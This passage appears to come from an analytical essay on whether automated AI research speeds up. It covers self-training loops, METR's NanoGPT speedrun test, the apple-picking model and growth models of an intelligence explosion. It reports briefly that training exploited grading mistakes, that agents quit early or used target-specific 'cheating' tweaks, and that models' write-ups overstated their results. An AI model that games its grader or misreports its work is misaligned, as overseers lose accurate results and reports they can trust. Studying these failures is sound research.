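In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies a similar worry to AI research as a whole. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects AI systems that do AI research inside a data centre to get better at the tests available there without becoming generally capable.

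The argument starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they can practise. For most work, the written record contains advice and commentary but not the work itself. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work. Where the work isn't recorded, a more efficient learner wouldn't help, because the relevant data don't exist. Simulation wouldn't help either, because researchers who can't observe success at a task can't tell whether their simulation rewards the right things. Some of the missing information, such as what customers will prefer, doesn't exist until people make choices.

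Reed's best concrete example, also from programming, is that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. A system trained against such a grader could raise its score without producing more software that maintainers would use.

The argument is weakest in its claim that ability depends so closely on practice at the same task. *Absolute Zero* (2025), a loop that trains only on coding tasks, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 42.6% to 46.4% in Li, He and colleagues' comparison. Dineen and colleagues' larger solver practised only mathematics, but its score on medical exam questions rose from 41.2% to 65.8%. Its score on a test of everyday reasoning fell slightly. Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected format, and all of it is on exam questions with known answers. These results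 are evidence against the idea that skills must be learned one at a time, but they can't show whether a system would improve at work that exams don't measure.

Reed admits that parts of the argument are guesswork and does not claim that superintelligence is impossible. The conclusion applies most strongly to systems cut off from users. A laboratory that deploys its models can learn from the results, though this takes time and money.

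### Loops that can run for long

A formal checker largely removes the problem of a spoiled reward. He, Zuo and colleagues note that a compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves, whereas a vote among the model's answers changes with the model. To earn a reward for a false proof, a system would have to exploit a bug in the checker or a formal statement that differs from the intended one. People can guard against the first by using several checkers, as independent mathematicians did for the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and against the second by reading the formal statement carefully. A training loop with a formal checker can run for a long time without anyone correcting the rewards, as long as it has new problems and a stable training recipe.

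Ordinary software tests are less reliable, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong, as one of Ju's programs did. A longer search is more likely to find such a program, so these loops need occasional audits.

Self-grading can also work where checking is much easier than solving. In a study by He, Zuo and colleagues, models graded their own solutions to puzzles about combining given numbers to reach a target. The grades became less accurate around training step 200, as training began to exploit mistakes in the grading, but accuracy then partly recovered and the models kept improving.

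When a model both writes the questions and grades the answers, with no outside check, most documented improvement is brief. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports little or no gain after the second round of a loop for search agents. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), performance peaked around the fifth or sixth round and then declined, as question quality fell from 68.5% to 43.6%. But *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a loop for questions about images that was still improving in its fifth and last round, so these loops don't all fail after the same number of rounds.

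Some of these training plateaus come from a shortage of material, not from damage. *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains a model to find places in satellite images, nearly levelled off after six rounds on the same data but continued to improve when the researchers repeatedly doubled the pool of queries. The outside material can also be modest, as in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which adds a small set of human-written examples to R-Zero's loop to steer the proposer.

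A loop that relies on its own judgement for broad or open-ended work can't safely run for long without outside correction, and its test scores may not reveal the problem in time. When Pu and colleagues let 5% of bad programs through their filter, the gap between the model's agreement with itself and its accuracy on the training questions grew from 16 to 44 percentage points, but its test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. A developer would have noticed the damage only by checking the training marks against answers from outside the loop.

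## How much do AI agents gain from more time and money on one research problem?

A developer can spend more on a finished model by letting it run longer or by starting more runs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more the model finds per extra dollar, and how much a human researcher would have found for the same money. METR has compared AI agents with human researchers since 2024, when it published RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that both attempted under equal time limits. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. Those agents are far behind current ones, but later agents have also started fast and slowed down sooner than people do.

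### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot is cheap and fast but reaches only the lower branches. A person is slower but can reach the whole tree. An apple is an improvement that nobody has made yet, and a low apple is simply one that the agent is able to find. In symbols,

improvements remaining = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H),

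where λ is the share of improvements within the agent's reach, x_A and x_H are the amounts spent on agents and on people, and r_A and r_H are the rates at which each finds improvements. Spending on agents doesn't appear in the second term, so no amount of it finds the improvements beyond their reach.

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the improvements, so λ = 0.3, and the rates per $1,000 are 1 for agents and 0.1 for people. These values are only illustrative. The share of improvements found is then:

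| Total spending | Agents alone | People alone | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| $1,350 | 22.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% |
| $3,430 | 29.0% | 29.0% | 36.8% |
| $10,000 | 30.0% | 63.2% | 67.3% |

Agents alone always leave at least 70% of the improvements unfound, and people overtake them at about $3,430. But it pays to switch to people much earlier, at about $1,350, because the decision depends on what the next dollar would find. At the start, agents find improvements three times as fast as people for the same money (0.3 against 0.1 per $1,000). The agents' rate falls quickly as they use up the low apples, and the two rates are equal when

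x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)] = ln(0.27/0.07) ≈ 1.35.

Earlier human work reduces both rates in the same proportion, so it doesn't move the switching point.

A second run adds little in this model. Agents find 28.5% of the improvements with the first $3,000, slightly more than the 25.9% that people would find for the same money. Another $3,000 spent on agents adds 1.4 percentage points, because they have already found nearly all the improvements they can. A second $3,000 spent on people would add 19.2 points to their total. Starting again from the original program wouldn't help the agents, since the same agent would mostly find the same improvements. Real runs vary more than the model assumes. Ju's second search on the particle-data program found a large saving that the first had missed, so the model probably understates the value of a fresh start when a run has settled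 on one approach.

A stronger model raises λ because it can find improvements that the old one could not. If λ rises to 0.5, agents can get down to 50% remaining, they are worth using until spending reaches about $2,200, and people don't overtake them until about $6,900. The new model can also return to a problem that the old one had exhausted and find the improvements between the old limit and the new one. A cheaper model with the same λ only reaches the old limit for less money. If r_A doubles, the best amount to spend on agents falls to about $1,050, and 70% of the improvements are still out of reach.

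Many economic models of automated research assume that AI either makes human researchers more productive or adds more researchers, and both assumptions lead to a lasting acceleration. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead brings a one-off jump, after which people go back to finding the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to be smoother, partly because companies release new models often and partly because people also use AI to speed up their own work, which the model leaves out.

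A developer may spend little on agents that contribute a lot. Cunningham (2026) shows this with a short calculation in *Expenditure on Agents*. A developer should keep spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar of value. At that point, total spending divided by total value equals the elasticity, which is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.1, the developer spends $1,000 on agents that produce $10,000 of value.

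Cunningham thinks that agents' returns are less elastic than people's, because agents tend to either do a task more cheaply than a person or fail to do it at all. He considers this more useful than claiming that agents have a ceiling, which would be hard to test without enormous budgets. The apple-picking model assumes such a ceiling.

It also assumes that people can reach every improvement. This was a reasonable simplification for optimisation problems in early 2026, but it fits mathematics less well now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A more realistic tree would have some apples that only agents can reach.

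### What $10,000 bought in the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR published a test of how much agents could improve a program that people had already worked on for two years. The program came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 graphics processors. Contributors set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026.

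Some of those records came from ideas that were useful well beyond the contest. Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, reduced the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. The AI-assisted records that Cunningham and Shetty describe brought smaller gains. One gained about 1.2% by replacing slow loops with faster library calls, and another about 0.9% by combining two operations on the graphics processor.

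METR gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, one run each. A run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including the graphics processors for experiments. Each agent had 32 of these processors and started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. The agents often declared the task complete without having tried very hard, so METR's harness kept prompting them to continue until they reached a large token limit.

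Training times vary by chance, so a search that keeps the fastest results will also keep some lucky ones. METR therefore retested each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, but GPT-5.5 had made the program about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

To compare these gains with human work, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. By that estimate, the horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and zero for the two models that made no real progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's conclusion that these amounts are tiny compared with the estimated $250,000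 of human work that had gone into the contest.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 reached a plateau at low cost, but the newer models were still finding improvements after thousands of dollars. Their returns diminished steeply, with each doubling of the budget adding roughly the same gain, so going from $2,000 to $4,000 helped about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. The apple-picking model predicts that the curve eventually goes flat, but we can't tell from six runs of this length whether it does.

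The contest's maintainer also reviewed the changes made by the two best models. The main ones were:

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule with a larger share for the final stage | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good optimisation |
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter attention window in the final stage | About 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule until the target is reached | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
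| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's values for the final check | 0.5% | Accept, good optimisation |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training text | 0.4% | Accept, good optimisation |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the network just before the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |

The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those ideas, the gains were about 0.9% and 0.5%, which METR estimates people could have achieved for about $2,250 and $1,250. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading, which the agent found by measuring where each training step spent its time. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, mostly different combinations of the same few settings.

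METR considered some of the rejected changes a form of cheating because they exploited the contest's exact target. For example, freezing part of a network just before it reaches the target saves time in the contest but may be useless in ordinary training. The maintainer was less critical, and thought some of the techniques were reasonable but too closely fitted to this target.

### How uncertain the comparison with people is

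The expenditure horizon depends heavily on what a human improvement costs. METR recalculated it under three assumptions:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 figure is higher than the budget of any run, so it must involve extrapolating the agent's curve. At the lowest human cost, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8.

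METR's middle estimate of $2,500 draws on interviews with two prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together made the program 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. A language model estimated the hours for the other records from the code and related discussion. Its estimates for the six known records were too low, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by about 1.6. This correction is crude because the model was sometimes much further off. One contributor remembered spending 40 hours on a record for which the model had estimated about seven.

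Even the interviews probably understate the human effort, because METR left out around 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking about ideas and discussing them. Spread over that person's 18 records, this time would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average that the two contributors reported for the six records. If human improvements took more work than METR assumed, the agents did better by comparison.

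The agents also started at a disadvantage because the March record already contained some AI-generated improvements, which left fewer easy ones to find. The agents' experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better harness would have wasted less money. But it doubts that lower costs would have raised the agents' largest gain, just as a higher r_A doesn't change the limit in the apple-picking model.

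The models could also have recalled known improvements instead of finding new ones. In earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and METR excluded those runs from its main results. When METR questioned the models about records set after the March 2026 starting point, none showed any knowledge of them. The gains of 1% and 1.5% therefore seem to be real discoveries.

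METR ran each model only once, which is too few runs to show how much luck affects the result. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The dollar figures describe an earlier generation of agents working alone and don't show the limits of current agents.

### Trying many small ideas

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, got a much larger gain from a simpler set-up in March 2026. His autoresearch project gave an agent a small program for training a language model. The agent changed the program, trained the model for about five minutes on one graphics processor, checked the result and tried again. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Cunningham and Shetty quote Karpathy as saying the improvements were real and he had not found them himself.

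Most of the changes they describe were adjustments to existing settings. Some only changed the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a training run, and a gain from a luckier seed may not carry over to other programs. Karpathy also found the agent "cagey" about open-ended ideas. His results are good evidence that an agent can persistently test small changes that a person has neglected, but they don't show that it can make a discovery like Muon.

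Karpathy's program probably had more easy improvements left than the one in METR's test, which had already been through a two-year contest with dozens of contributors. The larger gain in his project, 11% compared with 1–1.5%, therefore doesn't mean that he had a better agent. Gains can depend heavily on the starting point. In AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up programs, the agent achieved one of the largest gains, 142-fold, by replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard mathematical library.

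The mathematician Terence Tao has described a similar pattern in work on the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by Paul Erdős. In remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quote, Tao said that people had solved about fifty of the open problems with AI assistance and that around six hundred remained. He said AI had been good at searching the whole list systematically and solving the easiest problems. He compared the systems to machines that can jump two metres high and so get over any wall lower than that. When they fail, he said, they leave little partial progress for anyone to build on.

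This is a sweep across many problems, so its slowdown is different from a stall on one. The systems may solve fewer problems per month because the remaining ones are harder, even if a longer attempt at a particular problem would succeed. Tao expected people to repeat the sweep after the next big advance in models and solve a few more. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis later in the year fits his view that stronger models would solve harder problems, although it came from a directed effort on one problem.

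### Research that needs a new method or a judgement

Inventing a method is harder for agents than adjusting a program that already works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports on two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

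These models were newer than any in METR's speedrun test, so the difficulty persisted in a later generation. Two even newer models did better on Epoch's task but didn't fully solve it. They already knew of the human method, so it's hard to tell how much they could have invented themselves.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often this would happen. Still, an agent can finish all the coding and experiments without producing research that an expert accepts, and more time spent on coding won't necessarily make the research acceptable.

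AI agents probably gain less from a larger budget in open-ended research than in autoresearch, where an agent used a score to choose which 20 of its 700 changes to keep.

### Do newer models flatten later?

The speedrun is some evidence that newer models are better at using a larger budget. From the same starting program, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while newer models were still improving it after spending several thousand dollars. But these were single runs, and even the newer models gained little for the money.

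METR's capability update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of work and updates METR's time-horizon measure. A model's time horizon is the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

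The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of one working week could then really be about two days or more than two weeks. The analysis could not rule out that METR had used stronger testers on the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time too.

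Newer models' longer time horizons make it likely that their returns flatten later, but time horizons don't measure this directly. A model might take an hour to finish a task that takes a person a week, and gain nothing from a second hour. To find out where returns flatten, researchers would need to give old and new models the same problem and gradually increase their budgets, as METR did with the speedrun.

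METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a smaller pilot experiment in which participants used AI models and had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The newer model evidently helped people reach a given result sooner, but both groups might still eventually reach the same limit.

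METR researchers have also suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output. They offer this as a possible explanation for why OpenAI's underlying models began to improve much faster at predicting text in 2026, while two broad indexes of ability showed no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes their December 5 note. The indexes let models write at length before answering, so a model that uses that writing better can score higher without being much better at prediction. If the explanation is right, the point at which extra effort stops helping depends partly on a skill that differs between models.

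Progress is less clear on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The week-long horizon comes from the same update, so a model's ability to keep working productively on a programming task may be a poor guide to whether more time would help it on an open-ended one.

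### A limit of the problem or of the model

In the speedrun, the agents' progress slowed long before the possible improvements ran out. By July, the official record was faster than their best programs. Human contributors had also kept finding improvements, and METR roughly estimates that a 1% gain took them about as much work when training lasted a minute and a half as when it lasted three minutes. The models also stopped at different levels from the same starting point, which wouldn't have happened if the program alone had set the limit.

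The problem still affects how far a given model can get. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find fewer improvements in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, because checking whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and harnesses, which are cheap to test. The same model could therefore plateau early on one problem and much later on another. A model may also get further if it keeps training during the search. TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training its model while it works on a problem, beat the best human version of one graphics-processor program by more than 15%.

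If newer models or people can still improve on an agent's result, the agent's plateau is mainly due to the limits of that generation of models and its harness. This is the best explanation for the plateau in the speedrun. The problem itself is a more likely cause if several generations of models, and people using different methods, all stall at about the same level.

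## If ideas get harder to find, does progress slow down or stop?

A field can keep advancing after one of its problems is exhausted, because researchers move on to others. But the field as a whole may also run short of ideas. In *A golden age of science is coming*, Smith (2026) quotes the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange's remark that nobody can discover the system of the world twice. This could mean that the great discoveries run out, or only that each takes more work than the last. Economists have an equation that distinguishes these two possibilities.

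### Why constant effort doesn't lead to a ceiling

The equation is

(dA/dt)/A = R × A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys. The left side is its growth rate, R is research effort, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate that the same effort produces by 2^β.

If β were 0, growth would be proportional to the number of researchers, as Paul Romer's Nobel-winning growth model predicts. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, points out that postwar American data contradict this prediction. The United States does far more research than it did in the 1950s and 1960s, but its productivity grows more slowly.

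If effort stays constant and A starts at 1, the solution for any β above 0 is

A^β = 1 + βRt.

The right side grows for as long as research continues, so A eventually passes any level you choose. With β = 1 and R = 1, A rises by 1 in each unit of time, successive doublings take 1, 2 and 4 units, and the growth rate falls towards zero.

A different equation does have one:

(dA/dt)/A = R × (1 − A/K).

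Here growth stops as A approaches K, whatever the effort. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay by Toby Ord, uses an equation of this kind, the logistic, to show how growth could level off. With R = 1, the doublings compare like this:

| Doubling | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Maximum at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.7 | 4 | 1.8 |
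| 8 to 16 | 2.3 | 8 | Never |

After three doublings, the technology with a ceiling is well ahead of the one with β = 1 and almost level with the one with β = 0.5, so a good early record is weak evidence that a field has no ceiling. Ten times the effort would divide every number in the table by ten, but the last doubling on the right would still never happen.

### The researchers behind Moore's law

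Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that this doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

That figure gives a rough value of β. For growth to stay constant, R has to rise in proportion to A^β. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, a roughly three-million-fold increase, so 3,000,000^β = 18 and β ≈ 0.19. Each doubling therefore needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. With only the research staff of the early 1970s, the last doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two.

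For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3, so after each doubling of productivity, further growth takes about eight times as much research. They calculated that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. By this measure, returns diminished quite gently for Moore's law, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, because the number of researchers rose 18-fold while transistor density rose three-million-fold.

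These estimates assume that the ideas themselves are responsible. Ritter reports that the White House science office seems to blame problems at funding agencies and universities instead. If that is even partly right, the β for the whole economy is too high, because it counts badly organised research as a shortage of ideas.

In both cases progress continued because people kept adding researchers. The next question is what happens if the technology itself supplies them.

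### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Let A now be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Twice as many researchers rarely get twice as much done, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists allow for this by setting

R = A^λ,

where λ is at most 1. (It has no connection with the λ of the apple-picking model.) At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers adds only 41% to the research effort.

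The growth rate then becomes A^(λ − β). If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, growth speeds up; if r is 1, growth stays exponential; and if r is below 1, growth slows down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

They illustrate it with AI systems that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same computers can run two systems, then four, and so on. The outcome depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for a doubling rises:

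| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. In the last, the research force grows faster than the difficulty does.

Eth and Davidson call the first row a "fizzle", which is a little misleading because the software keeps improving. Each doubling in efficiency takes 50% longer than the one before, but the tenth arrives after about 19 years, when the software is a thousand times as efficient as at the start.

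In a second example of theirs, r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. Extending the example with the growth equation, efficiency rises about fourfold in the second year and 2.4-fold in the third. Growth of this kind follows a power law, with A proportional to a fixed power of time. With λ = 1 and r = 0.7, that power is about 2.3, compared with 0.7 if research effort had stayed constant. A feedback loop with r below 1 therefore speeds progress up a great deal, but the growth rate still falls.

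If r is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time under the equation. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects this to happen, and he points out that the equation leaves out the time each round of the loop takes, since somebody or something has to design and train the next system. If rounds have a minimum length, A can't become infinite by any particular date, though the minimum sets no upper limit on A. If each round also multiplies A by the same factor, growth settles into a fast exponential.

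### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson draw on estimates by Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as its measure of effort:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
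| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Four of the five estimates of r are above 1. Eth and Davidson give most weight to the one for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. But the 5th to 95th percentile range for that estimate of r runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data fit either a slowdown or an acceleration. A headcount also doesn't measure whether the researchers got better or worse. Preliminary analysis by Epoch suggested that r was at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

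These figures cover only efficiency. Counting new abilities, which also help research, would raise r. Allowing for the shortage of computing power for experiments, which a later section covers, would lower it. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives 0.5 to 2 as Eth and Davidson's range after allowing for that shortage, and puts the chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50%. It describes chip design as a stronger feedback loop, with r recently at about 5 when all research inputs are counted, close to the 1/0.19 that Moore's law implies.

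Nearly all this evidence comes from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some software improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. If researchers found those improvements because they had ever bigger computers to try them on, the estimates are too high for a world with a fixed stock of computers.

The value of λ is uncertain too. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that running more agents in parallel mainly solves problems sooner, and that the gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that the experimental data are thin. If he is right, λ is close to 0 for hard problems, and r is close to 0 as well. The growth equation then reduces to the case of constant effort, in which each doubling takes longer than the last but the doublings never stop.

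### How strong is the loop now?

The r of Eth and Davidson describes a future in which AI does all the research. To find out whether the present loop can sustain itself, we also need to know how much each improvement in AI raises the research effort of people and machines together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate this by multiplying three numbers:

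- the return to research, which is the same ratio λ/β
- the rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable
- the rise in capability when software becomes more efficient

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even when the number of people and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

They use 1 for the first number because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests, and use about 6.5 for the third number. The product then passes 1 if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

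The second number is the least certain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. They conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself at present, though it seems to be getting stronger.

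The conclusion is sensitive to the first number. The same paper lists several other estimates of how fast software improves, and putting them into its formula, with everything else unchanged, moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (first stage of training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
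| 2.5 times (first stage, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. I don't think this shows that an acceleration has begun, since the 9% is probably too high, but it does show how little the calculation can rule out. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't exclude a long and rapid acceleration.

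### Naam's case for slow gains

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more confident that the loop is weak. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As Smith (2026) summarises the case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, each increase in capability brings a smaller increase in speed, and maintaining the pace requires exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also sees no sign yet that progress is accelerating. He still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong, as other forecasters who underestimated AI have been.

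If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, as he estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues' other two numbers are right, then research effort rose about 1.3- to 1.6-fold over those 16 ECI points. That is much less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, but not far from the 1.4- to 2-fold gain technical workers reported in a METR survey.

With β = 1 and all other inputs fixed, a loop that weak would make software efficiency rise roughly in proportion to t^1.1 or t^1.25, barely faster than linear growth. A gain of 9% per point would give about t^2.4. None of these curves has an upper limit. In practice, the other inputs are not fixed, and as long as spending and computing power grow exponentially, software can improve exponentially too, even without a strong loop.

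One objection to this kind of argument is that progress can look slow or diminishing on one scale but not on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their progress looks roughly linear in Elo points but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithmic scale of those odds.

Suppose a program's odds of winning double every year, and so does the cost of the research. On the Elo scale, each year adds the same number of points at twice the previous year's cost, so returns seem to diminish sharply, but on the odds scale, twice the money buys twice the result. Both measures are correct, and we would need another reason, such as what users will pay for, to prefer one.

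This objection weakens the claims about the resources needed for each further point and the lack of visible acceleration. It weakens the estimate of the loop's strength less, because a different capability scale would change the second and third numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation in ways that cancel when the numbers are multiplied.

Progress can also speed up while its cost rises. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated even though each unit of it cost more, and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models went from poor to outstanding within a few years because their answers could be checked. He mainly argues that AI will soon supply a huge amount of research effort. He could be right about that even if ideas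 get harder to find as quickly as Naam thinks.

### What the undiscovered ideas are like

The growth equation doesn't explain why ideas get harder to find. Samuel Kortum offered an explanation in 1997, in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*. Research in his model is like drawing ideas at random from a large pool, and technology is as good as the best idea drawn so far. After many draws, most new ideas are worse than the best old one. The chance that the *N*th idea sets a record is 1/*N*, for nearly any pool. The size of the improvement, by contrast, depends on how common exceptionally good ideas are. A rough guide to the best of *N* ideas is the value that one idea in *N* exceeds:

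| Pool of ideas | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail (one idea in *x*² is better than *x*) | 3.2 | 32 | 316 |
| Thin tail (one idea in *e*^*x* is better than *x*) | 2.3 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |

With the heavy tail, constant effort gives the same pattern as the growth equation with β = 2, and a steadily growing research force gives steady exponential growth. With the thin tail, each hundredfold increase in effort always adds the same amount. Only the last pool has a ceiling. Records become rarer at the same rate in all three, so we can't tell from a long wait between breakthroughs which kind of pool a field is drawing from.

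In Kortum's model the pool of ideas doesn't change. Martin Weitzman argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that new ideas come from combining old ones, so each discovery adds to the supply. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Possible combinations soon outnumber what anyone could test, and growth is then limited by the capacity to develop them. The cost of testing therefore matters a lot in AI research. Cheap automated testing helps if many untried combinations are good, but Weitzman's model can't establish that they are.

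### Assumptions that produce a real stop

A steady decline in research productivity is not enough to stop progress in any of the models where A has no upper limit. Progress would stop only under a further assumption, and there are several candidates.

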